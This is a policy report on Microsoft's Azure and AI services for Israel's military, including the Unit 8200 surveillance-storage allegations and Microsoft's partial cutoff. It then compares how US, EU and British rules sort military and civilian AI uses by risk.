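Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rent storage, computing power and ready-made AI services in the company's data centers. Microsoft (2025) confirmed in a May statement that Israel's defense ministry buys software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services that include translation. Microsoft also helps protect Israel's networks from cyberattacks. The ministry also has Office and Windows licenses, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

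+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, a January 2025 investigation with the news site Local Call and the Guardian, found from leaked commercial records that dozens of military units had bought Azure services. The buyers included the military's lawyers and Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. Ofek also used Microsoft's communications and messaging tools during the Gaza offensive, according to *Revealed*, a Guardian story reposted by Palestina Komitee. A unit like Ofek can use ordinary office messaging software to discuss what to bomb.

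Translation made up about half of the ministry's average monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The records don't show what each unit used the services for. About a third of the purchases were for systems isolated from the internet, which the reporters took as a sign of combat or intelligence use. That inference is plausible, but the evidence is weak because isolated systems can also handle paperwork.

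An Associated Press investigation, printed in the Irish Examiner as *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, describes a three-year, $133 million contract between Microsoft and Israel's defense ministry that began in 2021. The contract made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. The service agreements included at least 635 subscriptions, listed by division, unit, base or project code word.

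By March 2024, the military's use of AI was nearly 200 times the prewar level according to the Associated Press, but 64 times according to +972 Magazine. They used different prewar baselines, which may explain some of the gap, and either figure could be high because prewar use was very small. The commander of the military's central computing unit attributed the increase to the ground invasion of Gaza, which overwhelmed the army's own systems and led it to turn to civilian companies.

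### From translation to targeting

In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen of Tampere University in Finland studied which military applications a developer could build from Azure's standard services. They first questioned Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about military uses of language models and judged its answers, then assessed Azure's language-model and text-analysis services.

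Copilot did well when researchers asked it to summarize a handbook and a mission report. It also suggested using language models to find patterns in intelligence, translate messages and draft reports, although someone would first have to transcribe any audio. When pressed, it responded that delays made language models poorly suited to situations that need immediate judgment. Its suggestions also changed when the researchers repeated a conversation on another day, and they considered this inconsistency a major concern for military use.

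Johansson and Riihonen concluded that Azure's ability to summarize and generate text could directly support many military applications, but they had severe concerns about access and security in a commercial cloud. Their work is a feasibility study, so it doesn't show that any military has built such applications. A chatbot's account of its own abilities is also weak evidence, which the researchers partly recognized by checking its claims.

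An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a real system with similar steps. The officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then search the text for things like people giving each other directions, and cross-check the results with Israel's own targeting systems to find locations. Those systems include Lavender, which scores people, and Gospel, which suggests targets for strikes. By this account, Microsoft supplied the language processing and Israel built the software that recommended targets.

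A translation error can contribute to a death even though the translation service never selects a target. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. But listening to the original recording is an extra step, and a hurried analyst may skip it. Transcription and translation models usually work best in English, so a model that handles an English business meeting well may still make mistakes on a phone call in Palestinian Arabic.

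The military told the Associated Press that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy," and have often helped reduce civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI.

### The allegations about Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American National Security Agency. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit had been storing the phone calls of millions of Palestinians on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

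The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from both sides then built a separate, customized area within Azure. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour." By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200.

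Storage is an ordinary cloud service, but in this account, having more of it changed what Unit 8200 could do. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it described as suspects, while Azure let it record nearly everyone and decide later whose calls mattered.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services | Microsoft's own business records | The Israeli military says Microsoft has not worked with it on storing or processing data |
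| Unit 8200 stored calls from mass surveillance on Azure | Intelligence sources and leaked documents; Microsoft found support for "elements" of the reporting | The military gave the same denial |
| Officers used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza | Three Israeli intelligence sources | Microsoft's first review found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone |
| Microsoft managers in Israel could tell what the unit was storing | One intelligence source | Microsoft says it was unaware of any surveillance of civilians |

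The military first said that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law. Its second statement, after publication, was a flat denial, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its records unless "working with" excludes simply renting storage. Several of the intelligence sources defended the project and said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Another said that when officers wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, they searched the recordings for an excuse.

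Microsoft said its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. It also said the unit had been testing security protections that Microsoft offers to banks, retailers and governments. Both sides' accounts could be partly right, because the same protections would work for a store's customer records and a secret archive of phone calls.

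### Two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated once, after employees protested and reporters described the military's use of Azure. It carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025 the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Fortune reported that the statement appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgment of its deep involvement in the war.

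Microsoft also said it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only part of what the ministry might have been doing.

Microsoft said the Guardian's August report contained "additional and precise allegations." On August 15 the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review with technical consultants. Six weeks later, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain ministry subscriptions.

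Microsoft and Covington relied on the company's own financial statements, emails, messages and internal documents, and did not open the ministry's files. Microsoft's records would show how much storage a customer had used and which AI services it had bought, but not necessarily whether the files held intercepted calls. Smith wrote that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The company already kept records of the Dutch storage, so the reviewers probably learned from the press reports mainly where to look and what the figures might mean.

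Microsoft did not publicly identify the unit or say exactly which term the ministry had broken. Smith based the decision on a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, but Microsoft's terms are broader. In May the company had said they prohibit using its services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations." Read literally, that would exclude most combat uses. Microsoft has not said in its statements on the case whether a lawful airstrike planned with Azure would count as prohibited harm. A unit could comply with the surveillance ban Microsoft enforced and still use Azure to manage targets.

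### Why a partial cutoff was possible

The disabled services ran in Microsoft's own data centers, so the company could turn them off without the ministry's cooperation. Anthropic could not turn off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks this way.

The ministry also ordered services through separate subscriptions by unit and project, so Microsoft could stop some of them without affecting Office, Windows or its cybersecurity work. If pay clerks and intelligence analysts had shared one account, Microsoft would have had to cut off both or neither. Dividing accounts this way, perhaps only to keep track of bills, makes it easier for a vendor to enforce limits on particular uses.

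Microsoft had an ordinary commercial contract with the ministry that incorporated its standard terms. It made exceptions for a few weeks after the October 7 attack, when it gave Israel emergency help to find hostages. During that time it judged requests individually, approving some and refusing others, which it doesn't normally do for a cloud customer.

Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would keep the military from moving the surveillance to another of the military's hundreds of subscriptions, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Thousands of terabytes would be hard to hide under another unit's name, but someone could probably send smaller batches of recordings to a transcription service without attracting attention. Microsoft also can't monitor the isolated systems, because they run on the customer's own servers.

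Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the records showed. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of the company's engineering support. An officer who had worked with Microsoft developers on a surveillance system before the war described them to +972 Magazine as if they were soldiers in the unit. But an engineer with an Israeli security clearance may not be free to tell managers in the United States what a customer is doing, so the employees best placed to notice a breach might be unable to report it.

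### Where the data could go

Microsoft's public review gave Unit 8200 at least six weeks to prepare. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the newspaper's August article and that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's final account also mentions reports of a planned move to a competitor. Nobody has publicly confirmed where the recordings are now.

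Moving stored data is expensive and slow, but the unit has little technical reason to stay with Microsoft. Johansson and Riihonen expected Amazon's and Google's clouds to support much the same military applications as Azure. Like Anthropic's limits on Claude, the cutoff applied to only one company's products.

### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google already had the contract for Project Nimbus, Israel's $1.2 billion program to move the computer systems of ministries and security bodies to commercial clouds. Microsoft had bid for the contract, which the government put out to tender in 2021, and lost.

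Globes describes two important differences between Microsoft's contract and those of Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google agreed to set up data centers in Israel, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators. People in the industry also believe that their agreements let the government collect data more freely and make it hard for either company to cancel on its own, though Globes cites neither the contract nor a named official for this. Its account also leaves unclear whether either company could suspend one service for one unit, as Microsoft did, without canceling the whole agreement.

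| | Microsoft | Amazon and Google under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Standard commercial terms | Special agreements with the government |
| Location of the data | At least partly in the Netherlands and Ireland | Data centers in Israel |
| Suspension by the vendor | Microsoft disabled services for one unit | Reportedly difficult |

Israeli officials had reasons to want such protection. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead courts to restrict cloud services to Israel, +972 Magazine reported. A government also can't easily run a war, or its hospitals and tax offices, on systems that a foreign company might switch off. But if a contract gives every use the same protection, the vendor has to keep serving a surveillance archive to keep serving the tax office. A government could negotiate guaranteed service for essential civilian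 uses and separate terms for intelligence work, but it would have to tell the vendor which services it used for intelligence.

A vendor with the right to suspend service still needs a way to learn of a breach. Emaan Haseem, a former Google engineer, told the Associated Press about testing a "sovereign cloud," a separate set of servers on which Google could not access or track data. Haseem later learned from news reports that Google was building one for Israel, according to the Daily Herald's *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war*. Google, which fired Haseem after a protest over the contract, did not answer questions about whether it was building one for the Israeli military. With such a system, Google would know even less about its customer's activity than Microsoft did and would depend almost entirely on leaks.

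### What has happened since

The inquiry spread beyond Unit 8200 in 2026. Globes reported in May that Microsoft had been examining other military units' use of its services and whether managers in Israel had been open with headquarters about it. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, and several managers responsible for governance left after the investigation, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. In its announcement, Microsoft said only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the office's growth, according to The National (2026). Globes relied largely on unnamed sources, so the link between the investigation and the departures is likely but unconfirmed.

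On May 7, five rights groups, including Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked Microsoft to publish its findings (EFF, 2026). In early June, the company released a short final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, but not Covington's full findings. The facts were the same as in September. Microsoft added that it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but it didn't describe any reply.

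Microsoft promised closer review of national security contracts before it signs them, periodic checks as circumstances change, clearer guidance for employees and more ways for them to raise concerns. It is also reviewing how it oversees security clearances outside the United States, which could help when engineers know more than headquarters does. None of these steps would let Microsoft inspect a customer's files. This lack of access protects hospitals and banks as much as armies, so it would be hard to change for one customer.

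The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one. Globes cites estimates that defense units have already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. If so, Microsoft's role will shift from supporting the ministry's intelligence work toward supporting its office work, but the ministry will still do both.

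The cutoff may also have unintentionally complicated a US prosecution over the October 7 attack. The evidence against the defendant, Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, who is from Gaza, includes six recorded phone calls from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that, according to a Shin Bet document in the case, Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and no ruling has been reported.

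If the report is accurate, it is further evidence that Azure held intercepted calls, which the military has denied. It also suggests that the disabled storage served more than one agency or purpose. Unit 8200 had reportedly backed up the data before the cutoff, but a court that wants the original may not accept a copy, even one good enough for an analyst.

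## How US rules sort the same model by risk

Microsoft acted against one Israeli unit only after reporters had pointed it to the unit. A government can restrict its own staff directly, and the United States does this for AI mainly by sorting uses into risk tiers. For the Pentagon, the tiers come from a budget office memo on ordinary government AI, a White House framework on AI in national security systems, and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

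Only the budget office memo is settled. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the framework and ordered a replacement policy and an update of the weapons directive, both due by September 3. No updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. It is unclear whether the government has issued the new policy.

### Ordinary government AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for most AI in federal agencies. Its 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's rights, privacy, health, safety or access to employment, or on critical infrastructure or classified information. A use can be high-impact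 even if a human oversees the decision.

The memo also lists uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on the pay or promotion of federal employees and attacks that could seriously injure people. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes;
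- complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, which an independent reviewer checks and the official accepting the risk signs;
- monitor the AI for harm and for changes in how people use it;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
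- collect feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations."

M-25-21 applies to the Pentagon, but not to AI that forms part of a national security system. OMB left those systems to the Pentagon's own guidance, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025). The Pentagon is also exempt from the annual inventory of AI uses that most agencies must publish, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excuses it from certifying its use of common commercial AI products. The Pentagon must still publish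 summaries of its waivers where law and policy allow, but without an inventory, outsiders can't tell how many uses should have followed the rules.

The exemption therefore depends on what counts as a national security system. The legal definition (44 U.S.C. § 3552) covers systems for intelligence, command, weapons, codes and codebreaking. It also covers systems critical to a military mission, except those for routine business such as payroll and personnel management. Any system that the government protects at all times as classified also counts, even if it handles routine business. A payroll tool on an unclassified network is thus normally subject to M-25-21, but the same tool on a secret network probably isn't.

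### The rescinded framework for national security

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered the systems that OMB's rules left out. It had three categories: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel.

Some prohibitions were absolute. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Others were conditional, including the two most relevant to targeting. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader.

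The framework classed AI as high-impact if its output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, human rights or safety, among other things. It presumed that high-impact uses included using AI to label someone a suspected terrorist, to identify people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, or as the only means of producing finished intelligence.

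The personnel category had a lower threshold. It applied when AI was a "significant" basis, rather than a principal one, for a decision with a serious effect on a service member, civilian employee or person with a job offer. The list included hiring, pay, promotion and medical diagnoses.

For both high-impact and personnel uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the AI under realistic conditions, take measures against bias and overreliance on AI, train operators and continue monitoring the system. They also had to arrange an independent evaluation where practicable. Agencies were not supposed to use the AI if its expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

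For personnel uses, agencies also had to consult the workforce, notify people and obtain their consent as appropriate, tell them when AI had informed a decision against them, and offer human review of a disputed decision where practicable. A chief AI officer could waive a required practice for up to a year at a time.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argued that the Biden-era memorandum behind the framework had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates." Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, orders rigorous testing, and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. But the new memorandum has no list of prohibited or high-impact uses, and the privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum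 Removing Guardrails on AI* that it tells agencies little about how to protect rights in practice.

The criticism of the memorandum itself is fair, but Trump left the details to the policy due in September. He told the drafters to make that policy as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, so it could bring back a high-impact tier for national security systems.

### The weapons directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition includes systems that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous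 weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

Both kinds need realistic testing, a legal review, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering before development and the undersecretary for acquisition before fielding.

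Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. Autonomous weapons that use only nonlethal, nonkinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The review may have been used rarely. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not discuss whether that had changed.

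### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems," a term defined in a separate department dictionary. Its examples of semi-autonomous functions include identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators, prioritizing selected targets and timing fire. Maven does some of these things, but the examples describe functions of weapon systems. The directive would therefore cover a tank's fire-control computer but might not cover similar software at a headquarters.

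Lawyers could argue either way about whether Maven is part of a weapon system. It has sent fire orders directly to a rocket launcher, which suggests that the software and the launcher can operate as a single weapon system. But Maven also handles requests to share intelligence with allies, and it would be odd to call that part of the platform a weapon. If the department treated Maven as part of a weapon system, the rules on testing, training and legal review would apply, but senior approval would be unnecessary as long as a person selected the targets. A chatbot that only suggests strike options to a planner probably falls outside the directive.

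If an officer presses one button to approve a hundred strikes recommended by software, the officer has formally selected every target, so a weapon connected to that software could also count as semi-autonomous. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never been clearly defined. The directive sets no minimum time for examining each target.

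Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the pending update should tighten these categories, which may not suit platforms that use AI in new ways. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a June 2026 letter that a hurried rewrite could endanger American and allied troops, especially if it shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgment.

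### One model in four jobs

Suppose the Pentagon installs the same language model on GenAI.mil and on a secret network. Staff use the unclassified copy to answer pay questions and rank employees for promotion, and the secret copy to summarize intelligence and propose strike options. The table shows how each rule would treat these uses.

| Use | M-25-21 | 2024 framework (rescinded) | Directive 3000.09 | Who must approve the AI for this use |
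|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a pay question | Covered, but not high-impact if it only explains the rules | Not covered on an ordinary office system | Not covered | No specific official |
| Rank staff for promotion | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for the decision | Not covered on an ordinary office system; a personnel use on a national security system | Not covered | An official who accepts the risk in writing after an independent review |
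| Summarize intelligence | Exempt | High-impact if AI alone produced the finished analysis | Not covered | No official named in NSPM-11 |
| Propose strike options | Exempt | No specific presumption, but possibly high-impact under the general definition | Probably not covered; semi-autonomous if part of a weapon system | No senior official under the directive; a commander approves each strike |

The tier can change with small differences in how people use the AI's output. If a chatbot only explains a housing allowance, the finance office still decides what to pay. If the office let the chatbot settle claims, the use would probably become high-impact. A promotion board could argue that an AI ranking is not the principal basis for its decisions if members score the candidates themselves and use the ranking only as a check. That argument would be weak if the board's final order nearly always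 matched the AI's.

OMB's presumption about promotions refers to "Federal employment" and doesn't mention military service. It clearly covers a civilian accountant, but a Marine might have to rely on the general definition of high-impact AI. The 2024 framework avoided this uncertainty by naming service members.

For intelligence, the 2024 framework distinguished between AI that assisted an analyst and AI that replaced one. An AI summary that an analyst checked against the original reports and revised would not have been presumed high-impact. If the same office had distributed the AI's analysis as finished intelligence without an analyst's contribution, the use would have been high-impact and readers would have needed a warning.

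OMB's presumption about attacks has little effect on the armed forces, because software for commanding troops is part of a national security system, and OMB's rules don't cover those systems. The 2024 framework left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09, so software that recommends strikes but isn't part of a weapon had no tier of its own. The framework's other rules could still apply to some of that software's tasks, such as estimating civilian casualties or deciding that a particular person was a terrorist.

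Moving a tool to a different network can change its risk tier as much as giving it a different task. If the department moved the promotion ranking to a secret network, M-25-21 would probably stop applying, although an unfair ranking would harm the same employees. Until June 2026, the framework would have covered the ranking there and added its personnel safeguards, but now the employees' protection would depend on the replacement policy. The planned extension of GenAI.mil to classified networks makes this a practical problem.

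### More safeguards for a promotion than for a strike

US rules can require more documented safeguards when AI ranks civilian employees than when it recommends a strike. An official who wants to use AI to rank employees needs test results, an impact assessment, an independent reviewer and a signature, and a rejected candidate may be able to appeal. Neither M-25-21 nor Directive 3000.09 requires any of this for a chatbot that proposes strikes if the department considers the chatbot part of a national security system but not part of a weapon.

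The comparison leaves out safeguards that don't concern AI specifically, such as legal advice and "no strike" lists. A supervisor choosing someone for promotion has no equivalent of the rules of engagement. Some personnel safeguards would make no sense in war, since a force can't notify enemy soldiers that AI has selected them or offer them an appeal.

Advance testing, independent review and a signed acceptance of risk could apply to both office and targeting uses. Secrecy justifies withholding the results from the public, but not skipping the work. OMB's impact assessment must also address whether the data is good enough for its purpose. For a targeting tool, that requirement might lead a reviewer to ask when someone last checked the target records. This matters because an outdated record was behind the Minab school strike.

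### The case for judging each use

The strongest reason to sort AI by use is that the danger depends on the use. If every model had to meet the standard for its riskiest use, a clerk couldn't get help with a travel claim until the model had passed tests designed for targeting. Reviewers would also spend time on travel claims that they could have spent on strikes. M-25-21 tells agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to the expected risk, and it applies its rules to the AI function rather than to the system around it.

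Supporters can add that AI-assisted strikes are still regulated, because the laws of war apply to every attack, whatever tier the software is in. A commander who orders an attack on a hospital can't use the software's risk category as a defense. NSPM-11 also keeps commanders accountable for how their organizations use AI.

But these laws govern the attack and leave most questions about the software open, such as how many test cases a language model must pass before a planner sees its suggestions. A commander can also decide reasonably based on the available information, break no law, and still hit the wrong building because a tool left something out. Testing requirements are meant to prevent such mistakes.

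Use-based tiers are poorly suited to faults in the model itself. Congress took a different approach to models from China and other countries it considers adversaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on Pentagon use of AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers, with waivers for some research and national security work. This blunt rule covers office work too. The Pentagon could combine the two approaches by checking every model once for faults that all users would share, then assessing its serious uses individually.

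### New uses without a new approval

People can start using an approved platform for riskier work without installing new software. Suppose an office builds an agent on GenAI.mil to put promotion files into a standard format. A few months later, a supervisor asks it which five candidates look strongest and begins to rely on the answers. The use is now high-impact, but the model, the vendor and the security approval are the same. People outside the office may not know about the change.

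M-25-21 covers this situation in principle, because its definition of a "significant modification" includes a significant change in the context, scope or intended purpose of an AI application. But the memo places the plan for reassessing a use inside the impact assessment, which is mandatory only for high-impact AI. An office that considered its formatting agent harmless would therefore have no assessment to reopen. The chief AI officer can reclassify a use at any time, but must first learn that it exists.

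A new version of the model can also count as a significant modification if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. The Pentagon plans to deploy new models within 30 days of release, so officials could have to decide every few weeks whether a new version meets that test.

Directive 3000.09 has more concrete triggers for autonomous weapons, requiring a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This works fairly well for a missile, whose designers can list its intended targets, but it can't work for a general-purpose assistant outside the directive, because nobody approved a set of missions to compare new uses against.

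The department could narrow the gap by checking a sample of prompts for uses such as ranking named employees or choosing targets. Staff would have less privacy, and some would word their requests to avoid notice. Still, these checks would be more reliable than expecting every supervisor to notice when a routine use becomes a high-impact one.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The department can also waive rules that Congress has not written into law. In the January 2026 Department of War strategy, Hegseth gave this power to a monthly "Barrier Removal Board," which the undersecretary for research and engineering was to establish.

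That description fits the department's ethical principles for AI, many of its testing and security policies, and Directive 3000.09. The strategy doesn't name the directive as a target or exempt it. The directive already has its own waiver, which the deputy secretary can grant only for urgent military need. If the board could also waive the directive, the undersecretary who must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins would run a body that could remove the other required approvals.

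The board's power over M-25-21 is more doubtful, because OMB issued that memo and gave the power to waive its practices to each agency's chief AI officer, who can't delegate it. The board can't waive acts of Congress or the laws of war.

The board could still do useful work by cutting the duplicate paperwork that departments accumulate. An office shouldn't have to repeat an entire security review for software that another command has already installed, and Hegseth wanted offices to accept one another's security approvals more quickly. But a team delayed by a requirement may see it as a barrier, even when it protects someone else. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or consult the department's independent testers.

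### What Congress has required

Congress has put a few safeguards outside the board's control. Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to report waivers issued under the department's guidance on autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, the section also gives lawmakers a view of the department's legal analysis. It doesn't cover targeting software that the department has decided is not a weapon.

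U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the same act, comes closer to addressing mixed deployment. It orders the Pentagon to create a team that will write a standard method for assessing AI models. The team must set levels of assessment "based on ultimate use case-based risk" and develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses in both military and nonmilitary activities. If the process works as written, the promotion ranking and the strike options would go through the same system but could receive different levels of scrutiny.

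| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Establish the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on AI in each functional area |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment method and governance structure |
| January 1, 2028 | Complete assessments of all major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Disband the team, after choosing another office to take over its work |

A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and support either military operations or the department's own functions, including personnel work. It must also be connected to an important information system, such as one whose compromise would seriously harm people or operations. GenAI.mil and Maven both far exceed the user threshold and probably meet the other conditions. A small tool that helps 40 people choose targets would be exempt from the mandatory assessment, even though its mistakes could be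 far worse than those of a popular writing assistant.

The law puts the department's chief AI officer in charge of the team. That officer's organization also runs GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform, so it would help judge its own products. Congress reserved seats for technology and acquisition officials but none for the independent operational testing office, although the secretary can add it. The schedule is so slow that a model released in January 2026 could be several generations old before the first round of assessments is complete.

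For intelligence summaries, Lawfare cites separate provisions that direct intelligence agencies to track the accuracy, fairness and lawfulness of their AI and to set risk-based testing standards for common uses. These provisions also apply to intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, but not necessarily to a combat unit summarizing its own reports.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defense act that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would require ways for people to supervise and stop the systems it covers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The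 draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI for nuclear targeting. Its protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

Records of target selection could be especially valuable for decision-support software, if the final law covers such software. Investigators could see which options an AI ranked highly, what data it used and how long a person spent on the choice. The draft would give the operational testing office a large role in checking these systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

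Other bills focus on contracts. Senate bill S. 4656 covers agreements to host a model or integrate it into another system, as well as agreements to develop one. It could therefore apply to a company like Palantir, which connects other firms' models to Maven. Several Democrats, including Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, offered their own proposals on military AI.

The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft, has section titles for both an incident-reporting program and an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework." Faster deployment and incident reporting can work together only if staff recognize errors as incidents.

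## How EU and British rules treat systems with civilian and military uses

In the United States, the main civilian AI rules exempt national security systems, so an office can take a promotion-ranking tool out of those rules by moving it to a secret network. The European Union's AI Act applies according to purpose, so it can cover one of a defense ministry's uses of a system but not another. Britain has left the EU, and its Ministry of Defence has a single internal policy for nearly all of its AI, from personnel software to targeting.

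### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" companies sell them or organizations use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*).

The EU AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever type of organization uses them. A private contractor that uses AI to analyze drone video for an army is outside the act, but a defense ministry isn't automatically exempt. Because the exemption applies only "in so far" as a system is used for those purposes, the act can cover some uses of a system and not others.

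Recital 24, an explanatory paragraph in the act's preamble, covers systems with both civilian and military uses. Recitals don't create duties themselves, but judges use them to interpret a law. The table shows how Recital 24 works. A "provider" is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

| Purpose for which the provider supplied the system | How the ministry uses it | Result |
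|---|---|---|
| Military only | Targeting | The act doesn't apply |
| Military only | Targeting, and later a civilian purpose, even temporarily | The act applies to the civilian use, and the ministry must make the system comply |
| Military and civilian | Both | The provider must make the system comply, but the military use stays outside the act |
| Civilian only | Targeting | The act doesn't apply to that use |

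A ministry that uses one system for both targeting and staff promotions would therefore have to meet the act's requirements for the promotions, but it wouldn't have to show a regulator how it chooses targets.

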